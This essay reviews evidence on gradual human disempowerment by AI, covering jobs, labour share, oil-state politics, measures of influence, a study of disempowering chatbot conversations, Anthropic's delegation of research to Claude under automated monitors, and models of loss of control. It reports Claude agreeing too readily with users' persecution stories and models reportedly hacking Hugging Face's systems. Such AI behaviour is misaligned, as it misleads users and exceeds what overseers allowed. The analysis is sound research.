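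Two details are consistent with AI being responsible. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and is flat or rising where AI assists them. Firms also seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing those they have, as one would expect cautious employers to do at first. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and account for higher interest rates and remote work.

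They nonetheless describe the findings as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education. The groups had begun to diverge somewhat before AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the exact method than before.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same damage in unemployment and did not find it. They used the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Because graduates enter the job market in early summer, they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the four previous years. The group's unemployment rate in summer 2026 was 7.3%,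 within the earlier range of 6.3% (2022) to 7.8% (2024), according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026).

Young graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate excludes people who want a job but have not looked for one recently. When Fairlie and Wu included them, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

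Both findings can be true. Suppose a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer takes a job at a school instead. The payroll data would show one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation, but the unemployment figures would not change. The payroll study is therefore better suited to detecting whether AI is closing off certain careers, and the survey is better suited to detecting whether it leaves people without work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument eventually depends on people being left without work, because a worker who moves to another job still earns, pays taxes and can strike. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't rule out a modest effect, and Fairlie and Wu warn that graduates in 2027 and later could be hit harder if firms use AI more intensively.

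Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for young people's difficulties in the job market. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, perhaps because managers find it hard to train beginners from a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that remote work does not obviously explain why the losses are concentrated where AI automates tasks. So AI may well have reduced hiring for some entry-level jobs, but nobody has shown that it has reduced the total amount of work available to people.

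### The labour share is falling, but AI may not be the reason

Labour's share of American output is lower than Kulveit and colleagues' baseline suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labour's share of output in businesses outside farming at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau's next release gave 53.0% for the third quarter, also a record low according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), so the Bureau must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

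Another measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income generated in the country, fell to 49.6% in the same quarter from a peak of about 58% in 1970, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece*. Both measures are falling, but their levels differ because they cover different parts of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues take their 60% partly from the Penn World Table, an international database that begins in 1950 and so cannot by itself show a century of stability.

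The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of most of the decline. Labor's share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists have blamed cheaper computers, imports from countries such as China, weaker unions, and the growth of very profitable "superstar" firms, all of which long predate 2022. The share has fallen faster since the beginning of 2025, and AI could be contributing, if only through the enormous profits of the companies that sell chips and computing.

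The labour share can fall without machines replacing anyone. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.1%, while pay per hour rose by 1.0% after inflation. Workers kept their jobs and earned slightly more, but their employers' income grew faster. Higher profit margins can lower the labour share as much as automation can, so the share alone is a poor indicator of how far AI has replaced people.

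Some of the share that workers have lost also goes to depreciation, the wear and ageing of equipment, rather than to profits. In Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*, the economist Ray Perryman points out that depreciation takes up nearly 17 cents of every dollar of income, and that computers and software wear out quickly. Even after he subtracts depreciation and taxes, the share of income going to profits, interest and rents rises from about 17% in 2000 to 22.6% recently. Income has therefore shifted from workers to owners, though by less than the headline fall in workers' share.

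### More money and a smaller share

The labour share is the share of income that goes to workers, but households also care how much income there is in total. If output rises from 100 to 300 while the labour share falls from 60% to 10%, wages fall from 60 to 30 and capital income rises from 40 to 270. If the government then takes 20% of that capital income and gives it to workers, they receive 54 on top of their wages, or 84 in total.

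| | Before | After, without a transfer | After, with a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 30 | 84 |
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 10% | 28% |

Workers can buy 40% more than before if prices stay the same, but their share of income has fallen by more than half. The state now provides 64% of their income, a shift in burden that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Transferring about 11% of capital income would restore workers' old income of 60, while restoring their old share would take about 56%. A government could therefore protect living standards with a fairly modest tax and still leave most economic power with the owners of capital.

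The United States has already seen a mild version of this. Hindustan Times reports that since the end of 2000, output per hour has grown by 66% and hourly pay by 25% after inflation, although differences between inflation measures explain part of the gap. American workers are better off than they were, but they receive a smaller share of what they produce. Korinek and Suh's baseline model leaves out the question of who benefits, because a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. If wages collapse in the model, that household's income only shifts from labour to capital. The conclusion that falling wages would make households poor therefore also depends on the fact that most people own little capital.

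Workers' bargaining power can fall faster or more slowly than their income. In the earlier numerical example, when machines can do 60% of tasks, a strike by half the workers cuts output by 44%. When machines can do 90%, the same strike cuts it by 9%, because only a tenth of the tasks still need people. But if every worker stopped, output would fall to zero in both cases, because the economy needs every task and machines cannot do them all. Workers as a whole would stay indispensable until machines could do the last task, long after individual workers had become easy to replace.

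This gives labour more leverage than its wages suggest, but only if people can organise an almost complete strike. The model also exaggerates their leverage, since a real economy can do without some services for months. And a small, essential group might not use its power for everyone else. For example, the last few thousand people who could keep the power grid running might demand high pay for themselves.

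### Taxation, representation and the rentier state

Kulveit and colleagues rely largely on history to connect the loss of economic value to the loss of political power. They cite the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers had to bargain with the people who had the money and soldiers they needed for war. Rulers granted assemblies, legal rights and eventually public services in exchange for taxes and military service. The English king Charles I governed without a parliament for eleven years, but in 1640 he had to summon one because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots.

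In Tilly's account, some rulers who needed resources shared power, while others used force. Where trade and money were plentiful, as in the Dutch cities, rulers negotiated because merchants could refuse to lend or could move their wealth elsewhere. In Russia, where there was less money to tax, rulers relied on landlords to force peasants to provide labour and soldiers. The tsars needed their peasants as much as other rulers needed their subjects, but the peasants became serfs. A ruler's need leads to representation only when people can withhold what the ruler wants and bear the consequences.

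Tilly argues that governments bargain with whoever holds the resources they need. If so, the owners of AI companies would gain influence in an automated economy as workers lost it. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that ordinary citizens would suffer, but the state would answer to a few rich people, as Davidson expects, rather than to nobody.

Public education is another of their examples. They argue that states needed educated workers and so built schools, which helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan two generations later. But a 2022 article they cite in support, by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, argues that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflict to teach obedience. In such cases, states did depend on their people, but responded by trying to make them easier to govern.

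Kulveit and colleagues' closest modern example of a government that can do without its taxpayers is the rentier state, which lives on income from owning something scarce, usually oil. In a 1987 book, Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory that citizens who pay no taxes demand less of a say in government, while the government uses its money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The same might happen in countries that now depend on income tax and payroll tax if their governments came to live on the profits of AI companies instead.

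### Does oil wealth harm democracy?

Political scientists have argued over this for more than two decades. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he controlled for income, religion and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. He found some support for two explanations: that governments use oil money to keep taxes low and spending generous, which reduces pressure for democracy, and that they use it to pay for larger security forces.

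In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the method of comparing countries with each other. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark cannot show what oil did to Saudi Arabia, because the two countries already differed in many ways before oil production began. A weak state may also fail to develop other industries and end up both autocratic and dependent on oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800, to test whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect over the long run and, if anything, their results suggested that countries became slightly more democratic.

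Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period covered by Haber and Menaldo's data hid a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most oil production in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry, prices soared, and the money went to the state. Reanalysing the same data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely only after those events. This is plausible, and for the comparison with AI it suggests that political effects depend on who collects the profits as well as on how large they are.

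Other researchers have tried to separate cause from effect. Kevin Tsui (2011) used the dates and sizes of oil discoveries, which depend less on politics than production does. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes (2015) found that oil prolongs dictatorships mainly by protecting them from rival dictators, possibly because it pays for larger armies. Their result supports the view that oil strengthens autocrats, but gives less support to the idea that untaxed citizens stop demanding democracy.

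Smaller studies test the link between taxes and political demands more directly. Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a property-tax campaign in the Congolese city of Kananga, which the government had randomly assigned to some neighbourhoods. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. Luis Martínez compared Colombian municipalities and found that extra local tax revenue improved public services more than extra oil royalties did. Together, these results make it credible that a tax can increase both what citizens ask for and what they get. Neither study examined what happens when a rich democracy stops taxing work after a century of doing so.

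On balance, the evidence since the 1970s suggests that oil revenue helps autocrats stay in power, though researchers disagree about how much and why. There is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument would depend on that effect in most of the countries where people now have political influence to lose.

### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

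Norway had an elected parliament from 1814 and gave all adult women the vote in 1913. Oil companies found its first large oil field in 1969, and it has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. Its institutions already worked when the oil money arrived, so they could decide how to use it, and Norway put most of it into a public fund. But Norwegians also kept paying high taxes on their wages, so the state gained oil income while still depending on workers. A government could not copy that dependence if AI did most of the work.

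Venezuela is a more ambiguous case. Its democracy began in 1958, decades after its oil industry, and lasted about forty years, funded largely by oil. The political scientist Thad Dunning has argued that oil money can help democracy, because the rich have less reason to fear an elected government that does not need to tax them. Later, Hugo Chávez's government used high oil revenue to build support while it weakened the courts and the press. Dunning's mechanism would probably not help with AI, because the government would have to tax the rich, or at least their companies, to pay everyone else.

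Oil and AI also differ in who owns them. Most oil-rich governments own the oil or control the national company that extracts it, so their rulers don't have to bargain with private owners. AI companies today are mostly private and can move some of their business abroad, so a government that depended on taxing them would have to keep them content. The comparison becomes much closer if a state nationalises its AI industry, as oil producers did with oil in the 1970s.

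The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one important respect, because a state with oil still needs people to run its ministries, drive its tanks and keep order, even if it hires many of its workers from abroad. AI could reduce these needs as well as the need for taxes. Full automation might therefore lead to worse outcomes than any in the oil literature, though no country's history can show how much worse.

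Retired people are a better test than oil states of whether citizens need economic value to have political influence. They mostly do not work and would not fight in a war, and many live on public payments. Politicians court them anyway, although Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning implies that they should be easy to ignore. Andrea Campbell showed in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American public pension, made older people more active in politics because it gave them something to defend, so dependence on the state can lead voters to watch the government closely. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in a state that still relies on their working children, who expect to grow old too. Nobody knows whether votes alone, which have protected this large minority, would protect a whole population without work.

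Some evidence suggests that voters respond while the labour share of income is falling. Hindustan Times attributes the Democrats' large gains in the 2026 midterm elections partly to anger about living costs, and quotes an investment strategist who expects politics to "push back" if workers' share keeps shrinking. The election result is weak evidence that government responds to voters until the winners act on that anger, but it does count against the idea that political influence falls automatically with the labour share.

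For the economic links, researchers have measured fewer first jobs for young people in occupations exposed to AI, a record-low labour share, and pay that lags behind output. They have not yet established how much of this AI caused, and average pay has risen. The political claim, that governments would neglect citizens because AI had replaced their work, is an analogy with the measured effects of oil and local taxes. It has some support where an autocrat already controls the revenue, but very little where voters could remove a government before it stopped needing them.

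## Can human influence over institutions be measured?

Kulveit and colleagues expect economies, cultures and states to respond less and less to people. To check this, researchers need to measure how well institutions respond now, then repeat the measurement later. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that institutions were ever very responsive. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he called their preprint one of the smarter arguments he had seen but asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?"

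### Influence can fall without ever having been complete

Cowen's question has some merit. If people have never directed the course of history, AI cannot take that power from them. The Industrial Revolution and falling birth rates, for example, both happened without anyone voting for them.

But a defender of the slow accounts doesn't have to show that people were ever fully in control. It is enough that they had some influence and are losing it. For politics, a simple formula puts this in numbers:

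influence = share of policies adopted when most people support them − share adopted when most people oppose them

Suppose a government adopts 60% of the policies that most people support and 20% of those that most people oppose, a gap of 40 points. Twenty years later the figures are 45% and 40%, a gap of 5 points. Even at the start, the government often ignored its citizens, but judging by the gap, they have since lost most of the influence they had.

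Political scientists have tried to measure something similar. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy from 1981 to 2002 and found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect after accounting for rich people and interest groups. Other researchers later pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans disagreed on only 185 of the proposals, and that the rich got their way on just 53% of those. So researchers disagree about the baseline even for a well-studied democracy. If it is close to zero, voters have little political influence left for AI to remove. The formula also counts coincidence as influence, because a government may already want what its citizens want. A better test is whether policy changes after people change their minds.

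Cowen's second objection is that collusion is unlikely. He argues that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, with or without AI, but that societies hardly ever unite in that way. He also doubts that AI systems in China and America would collude with each other, and he expects "checks and balances forever". This is a better reply to stories of an AI takeover than to Kulveit and colleagues, who do not assume any coordination. Shops can each turn away a customer who has no money without conspiring against her. She is safe today partly because employers compete for her work and shops compete for her business, but that competition protects her less if she has no work or money to offer.

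His stronger point is that people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply. If ownership of AI spreads widely, many people will still have money and some of the influence that comes with it. A useful measure therefore has to record who owns AI systems as well as what they do.

### What the proposed metrics would detect

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, the share of cultural content made by people, and the complexity of legislation.

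AI's share of GDP would show whether income is moving towards machine work. It would isolate AI's effect better than the labour share does, since the labour share has fallen for many reasons besides AI. But national accounts have no separate line for AI. If an architect uses AI to design twice as many houses, statisticians record the extra value as her income or her firm's profit. Falling prices can also hide growth in the amount of work AI does. Suppose AI translates a million documents a year at 10 dollars each, and later 20 million at 10 cents each. It does twenty times as much work, but its revenue falls from 10 million dollars to 2 million.

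The share of corporate decisions made by AI is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because it would show managers handing over authority even while wages and employment looked normal. But it is hard to say who made a decision. If software reduces 1,000 job applicants to five and a manager picks one, the company's records show a human decision, although the software rejected 99.5% of the candidates. The measure can also overstate AI's influence, as when a board sets such tight rules for an automated purchasing system that its thousands of "AI decisions" merely carry out the board's wishes.

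Counting everything published would be a misleading measure of human influence over culture, because AI can produce millions of pages that nobody reads. If AI wrote 90 of every 100 articles but readers spent most of their time on the other ten, people would still have written most of what was read. Weighting the count by attention solves this problem but does not account for texts that people and AI write together. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts. A human byline therefore does not guarantee that the views are the writer's own, and an AI draft may faithfully express what a person asked it to say.

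The complexity of legislation is a proxy for whether citizens, journalists and judges can understand the law well enough to challenge it. Researchers can count words and cross-references and use centuries of old statutes as a baseline. But laws were getting longer before AI could draft them; the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 ran to more than 900 pages. Length can also be the wrong measure. A one-sentence law that lets a government's AI model set each person's benefits would score as very simple, even though it might produce results that nobody could explain.

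None of these metrics directly measures whether an institution would act differently if people wanted it to. They are still worth collecting early, because a baseline is hard to reconstruct later and any search for early-warning signals would need a long time series.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Researchers have made the most progress in measuring effects on individuals. *Who's in Charge?*, released in January 2026, examines how conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, affect users. Two of its four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack but also an interest in the results. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, supervised the project and also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is not independent support for that paper.

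The study's full definition of situational disempowerment has three parts, each a matter of degree: inaccurate beliefs about reality, value judgments that are not authentic to a person's values, and actions that conflict with those values. In the study's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the conservation she cares about, or draft a public comment that misstates her view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a driver who relies on GPS and cannot navigate by the stars is no less empowered.

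Transcripts rarely reveal a person's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and analysed them in stages:

1. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
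2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. Failing to correct a wrong statistic was mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot was severe.
3. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.
4. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or actions that a user had taken on false beliefs.

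| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
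| The same, in society and culture, and in healthcare and wellness | About 5% each |
| The same, in software development | Below 1% |

Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have an estimated 76,000 involving severe potential to distort beliefs. All four circumstances were associated with higher rates of potential and actual harm.

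In these cases, Claude more often agreed too readily with what users already believed, including elaborate stories of persecution, and the users then built on its agreement. It seldom invented falsehoods. Other users asked for the exact words to send to a partner or relative. Some sent the message and regretted it, with "it wasn't me" a typical comment.

Opus's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Rare categories are also sensitive to errors. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the 0.076%. Other errors lower the figures. The first stage missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and a user who regrets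 something a week later may never tell the chatbot. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

To look for a trend, they assessed more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics cannot explain all of the increase. But the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 are complaints about mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200, the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of worrying conversations is the same.

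Users also gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Users who had adopted distorted beliefs were still pleased, but those who showed signs of having acted against their values were less satisfied than average. Training an AI to maximise such ratings might therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program used in training to score replies by how likely people are to prefer them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, and the preference model picked the best. This selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, so the incentive looks weaker than the user ratings alone would suggest.

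The study also lacks a human baseline. People took bad advice from friends, fortune-tellers and newspapers before chatbots existed, and nobody has rated those interactions on the same scale. Without that comparison, even accurate rates could not show whether AI makes people's judgment better or worse overall.

### Adding up individual conversations

*Who's in Charge?* argues that teams of people and AI could carry these individual effects into society. This argument needs a further step to explain how distortions in many individuals combine into the behaviour of an institution.

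Individual distortions can cancel out. If conversations with AI changed the votes of 2% of the electorate in a referendum, with half switching to yes and half to no, the result would stay the same. If all of them switched from no to yes, the gap between the two sides would move by 4 percentage points, which would reverse many close votes. A rate per thousand conversations cannot distinguish these cases because the number of people affected is the same. Researchers would need to know the direction of each distortion and whether the same model pushes many people the same way.

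There is some reason to expect that it would. *Who's in Charge?* cites two 2024 studies in which people who used AI assistants produced more similar ideas and texts than people who did not. But several other things would have to happen before similar writing changed a law or company policy. Courts hear opposing lawyers and newspapers publish corrections, which may remove some errors before they affect anyone else. A hierarchy can amplify errors instead, because one minister who trusts a flattering assistant may have more influence than a million private users.

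The sample also fits the argument poorly, because the argument is about teams of people and AI competing in workplaces, and the researchers studied consumer accounts. About 40% of those conversations concerned software development, an economically important use. Disempowerment potential was rarest in these conversations and most common in those about private life.

Adding up all of these effects would still not measure gradual disempowerment. Under the study's definition, a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his values is situationally empowered, although he controls very little. The same is true of a laid-off worker who has accurate beliefs but whose vote has no influence. The researchers accept that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could occur with or without much situational disempowerment, so neither a high nor a low rate would refute it.

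### Claude's share of AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic has published a figure that resembles the proposed share of corporate decisions. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company wrote that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), it put a number on that share, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

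The rating uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* says that at level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, and none is at level 5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Its own models made the ratings, so errors in how they rate their own work could affect the result.

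A scale with a few broad levels can exaggerate change. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a small improvement in Claude could have moved them all to level 4 by August. The share can also rise without people giving anything up. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the fraction of work AI does doesn't account for how AI changes which work a company does. Suppose staff make 100 research decisions a month. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, then make 300 more about small experiments that nobody would have run before. AI's share of the decisions rises from zero to 75%, but people still make the same 100.

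The word "leads" may suggest more authority than level 4 implies. Like shareholders who leave a company to its managers, people who delegate a task can still take it back. They have lost influence over it only if they can't take it back, or if doing so would be so difficult or expensive that nobody would try. Airline pilots are somewhere between keeping and losing influence. Autopilots fly most of a typical flight, and pilots can switch them off at any time, but in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it worried that their skills were fading.

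Anthropic's other figures give limited evidence of how much control its staff keep. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of them to people, or one in 2,000. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behavior. Either way, human control here depends heavily on the software that selects which transcripts people see.

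Human review can also become the slowest part of the process. The Decoder, a news site, reports that this has already happened with code at Anthropic. The delay is evidence that people still have real influence, since a review that was only a formality would not cause a delay. But it also gives a company that wants to move quickly a reason to review less, which is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

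Companies can still stop work they have delegated. OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the external systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The pause came after the damage, but it shows that OpenAI's managers could still interrupt training.

Outsiders can check little of this so far. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI speeds up research, not who controls it. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish,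 an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster, but acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check.

A more direct measure of lost influence would be the time people need to take the work back. Two laboratories could both report that AI leads 26% of their work, yet one might be able to return to human-led research within a week while the other might need a year to hire and train enough people. They could measure this time with a drill, as hospitals practise treating patients while their computer records are switched off. If the same drill took longer every year, people would be losing influence over the work even if AI's share stayed at 26%.

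## Later attempts to write the path down step by step

Measurements are easier to interpret when a theory predicts which should change first and by how much. Since Kulveit and colleagues released their preprint, several researchers have tried to supply such a theory in flowcharts, probabilities or equations. The four most explicit attempts are preprints, and none lists a journal or conference that has accepted it, so they have probably had less outside scrutiny than the two prose accounts published in 2025.

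### A flowchart from capable AI to unaffordable necessities

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that writers on AI catastrophe seldom give concrete steps from today's systems to disaster. Chin describes six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control, along seven dimensions each.

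| Dimension | What it asks | Answer for gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | No |
| Competency | Does the AI do harm by succeeding at a task or by failing at it? | Varies |
| Entity | Do people, AI systems or both cause the harm? | Varies |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause it, or many that interact? | Many |
| Linearity | Does the harm follow a straight path, or one with feedback and cascades? | Feedback and cascades |
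| Reach | Does it mainly affect those involved, or outsiders too? | Those involved |
| Order | Is it a direct effect or a consequence of one? | Varies |

Some of these answers are doubtful. A bookkeeper who loses her job because a rival firm automates is an outsider to that firm's decision, yet the table classes the harm as affecting only those involved. In a summary of all six risks, Chin also classes gradual loss of control as a direct effect. But Chin's example of an indirect effect is political instability after mass unemployment, which closely resembles losing autonomy after losing work. The labels matter because Chin uses them to choose safeguards, such as impact assessments for harms that reach outsiders.

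The chain itself takes its scenario from Kulveit and colleagues:

1. Developers build AI with general capabilities.
2. People and companies use it widely.
3. It displaces people from jobs that pay.
4. People lose their autonomy and cannot afford what they need to survive.

The last step combines poverty with a loss of autonomy, but the two can occur separately. In relative disempowerment, for example, people lose influence while staying well off. Chin does not say whether poverty causes the loss of autonomy, results from it, or only accompanies it.

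The arrows between the boxes have no probabilities attached, and Chin acknowledges leaving out both probability and severity. An arrow could mean that one step guarantees the next, makes it more likely, or only makes it possible. The diagram would look the same whether the later steps were likely or unlikely to follow. If each of the three steps after the first followed nine times out of ten, the chain would run to the end 73% of the time, compared with once in a thousand if each followed one time in ten.

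The arrows have no conditions attached either, although losing a job leads to hunger only if other income fails to replace the wage. That condition appears among the remedies instead. Since nobody wants to prevent useful AI from existing, Chin recommends managing how it enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. A government that did so would prevent the last step in the chain.

Chin's historical precedent fits a different path from Chin's four steps. On 6 May 2010, a large sell order set off a chain of automated trades, and US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value before rebounding, within half an hour. Automated trading had spread for years before the collapse, which took minutes. This resembles Kasirzadeh's pattern of slow weakening followed by a sudden shock, and Chin defines gradual loss of control in Kasirzadeh's terms. But the four steps include no shock,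 and the market recovered the same day.

### A loop from public outrage to officials who cannot object

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes governments around 2049. "Policy myopia" is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting less visible long-term dangers. Sahoo's acknowledgements mention submission to a workshop, but do not name it. He argues that policy myopia is the main mechanism of gradual disempowerment, and his loop runs as follows:

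1. AI systems that compete for attention amplify whatever causes the most outrage.
2. Governments hurry to respond, and human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive.
3. They delegate more decisions to AI.
4. Officials get less practice at making decisions, and experts in prevention leave or move to emergency work.
5. People can no longer challenge the AI's recommendations competently, so delegating still more looks sensible.

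Elections and budget votes continue, but officeholders approve recommendations they cannot assess. AI systems keep pursuing the values people gave them decades earlier, even after public opinion has changed. Kulveit and colleagues mostly explain why a government would stop wanting to listen to its citizens. Sahoo adds a reason why a government that still cared might become unable to act on what they want.

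His model follows *C*, the capacity of human institutions to challenge and change what AI recommends. Let *D* be the share of decisions they delegate, and let *U* equal 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. With Sahoo's main estimates, the equation is

*C* next year = *C* × (1 − 0.08 × *D* − 0.09 × *U*)

If institutions delegate everything and never use their own judgement, they lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year and have 3.5% left after 18 years. If they delegate half their decisions and stay in practice, they lose 4% a year and have 48% left.

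Sahoo reports how long capacity takes to fall below a threshold after which rebuilding it is no longer feasible:

| Assumptions | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|
| Yearly losses of 3% from delegation and 2% from disuse | 40–50 |
| Losses of 8% and 9% (his main estimate) | 15–20 |
| Losses of 15% and 15% | 8–12 |
| Main estimate, with formal ways to challenge AI decisions and budgets weighted by impact | About 25 |
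| Main estimate, with protected budgets for prevention | About 38 |

A reader cannot reproduce these results. Sahoo says that outrage and lost capacity increase delegation, but does not give the formula for this or the value of the threshold.

A more basic problem is that the equation has no term for training, hiring or learning from mistakes, so capacity can fall or stay the same but never rise. An equation with losses and no gains would be expected to lead to the same end under every set of loss rates, though Sahoo regards this result as a sign of robustness. If a government delegated everything but trained enough people each year to restore 5 percentage points of capacity, capacity would level off at about 29% instead of approaching zero. The published equation also cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports under his full set of reforms, which include slower decisions and separate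 forums for debating values.

The sources for the loss rates include studies of outsourced manufacturing, privatised British prisons, Pentagon contractors and individual skills. Some of this evidence is a poor fit for the claims it is meant to support. Sahoo claims that complex skills fade by 10–20% a month without practice, and cites a 2009 article by Lewandowsky and colleagues, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. That article argues that short-term memories do not fade simply because time passes.

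Sahoo also tests the model against the US federal budget. He finds that prevention spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The percentages cannot be right as described. If $150 billion were 86% of the budget, the whole budget would have been about $174 billion, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Perhaps he divided by prevention and emergency spending alone. Even with correct percentages, the figures could show that crises crowd out prevention but not that AI makes this worse, because advanced AI did not draw up these budgets.

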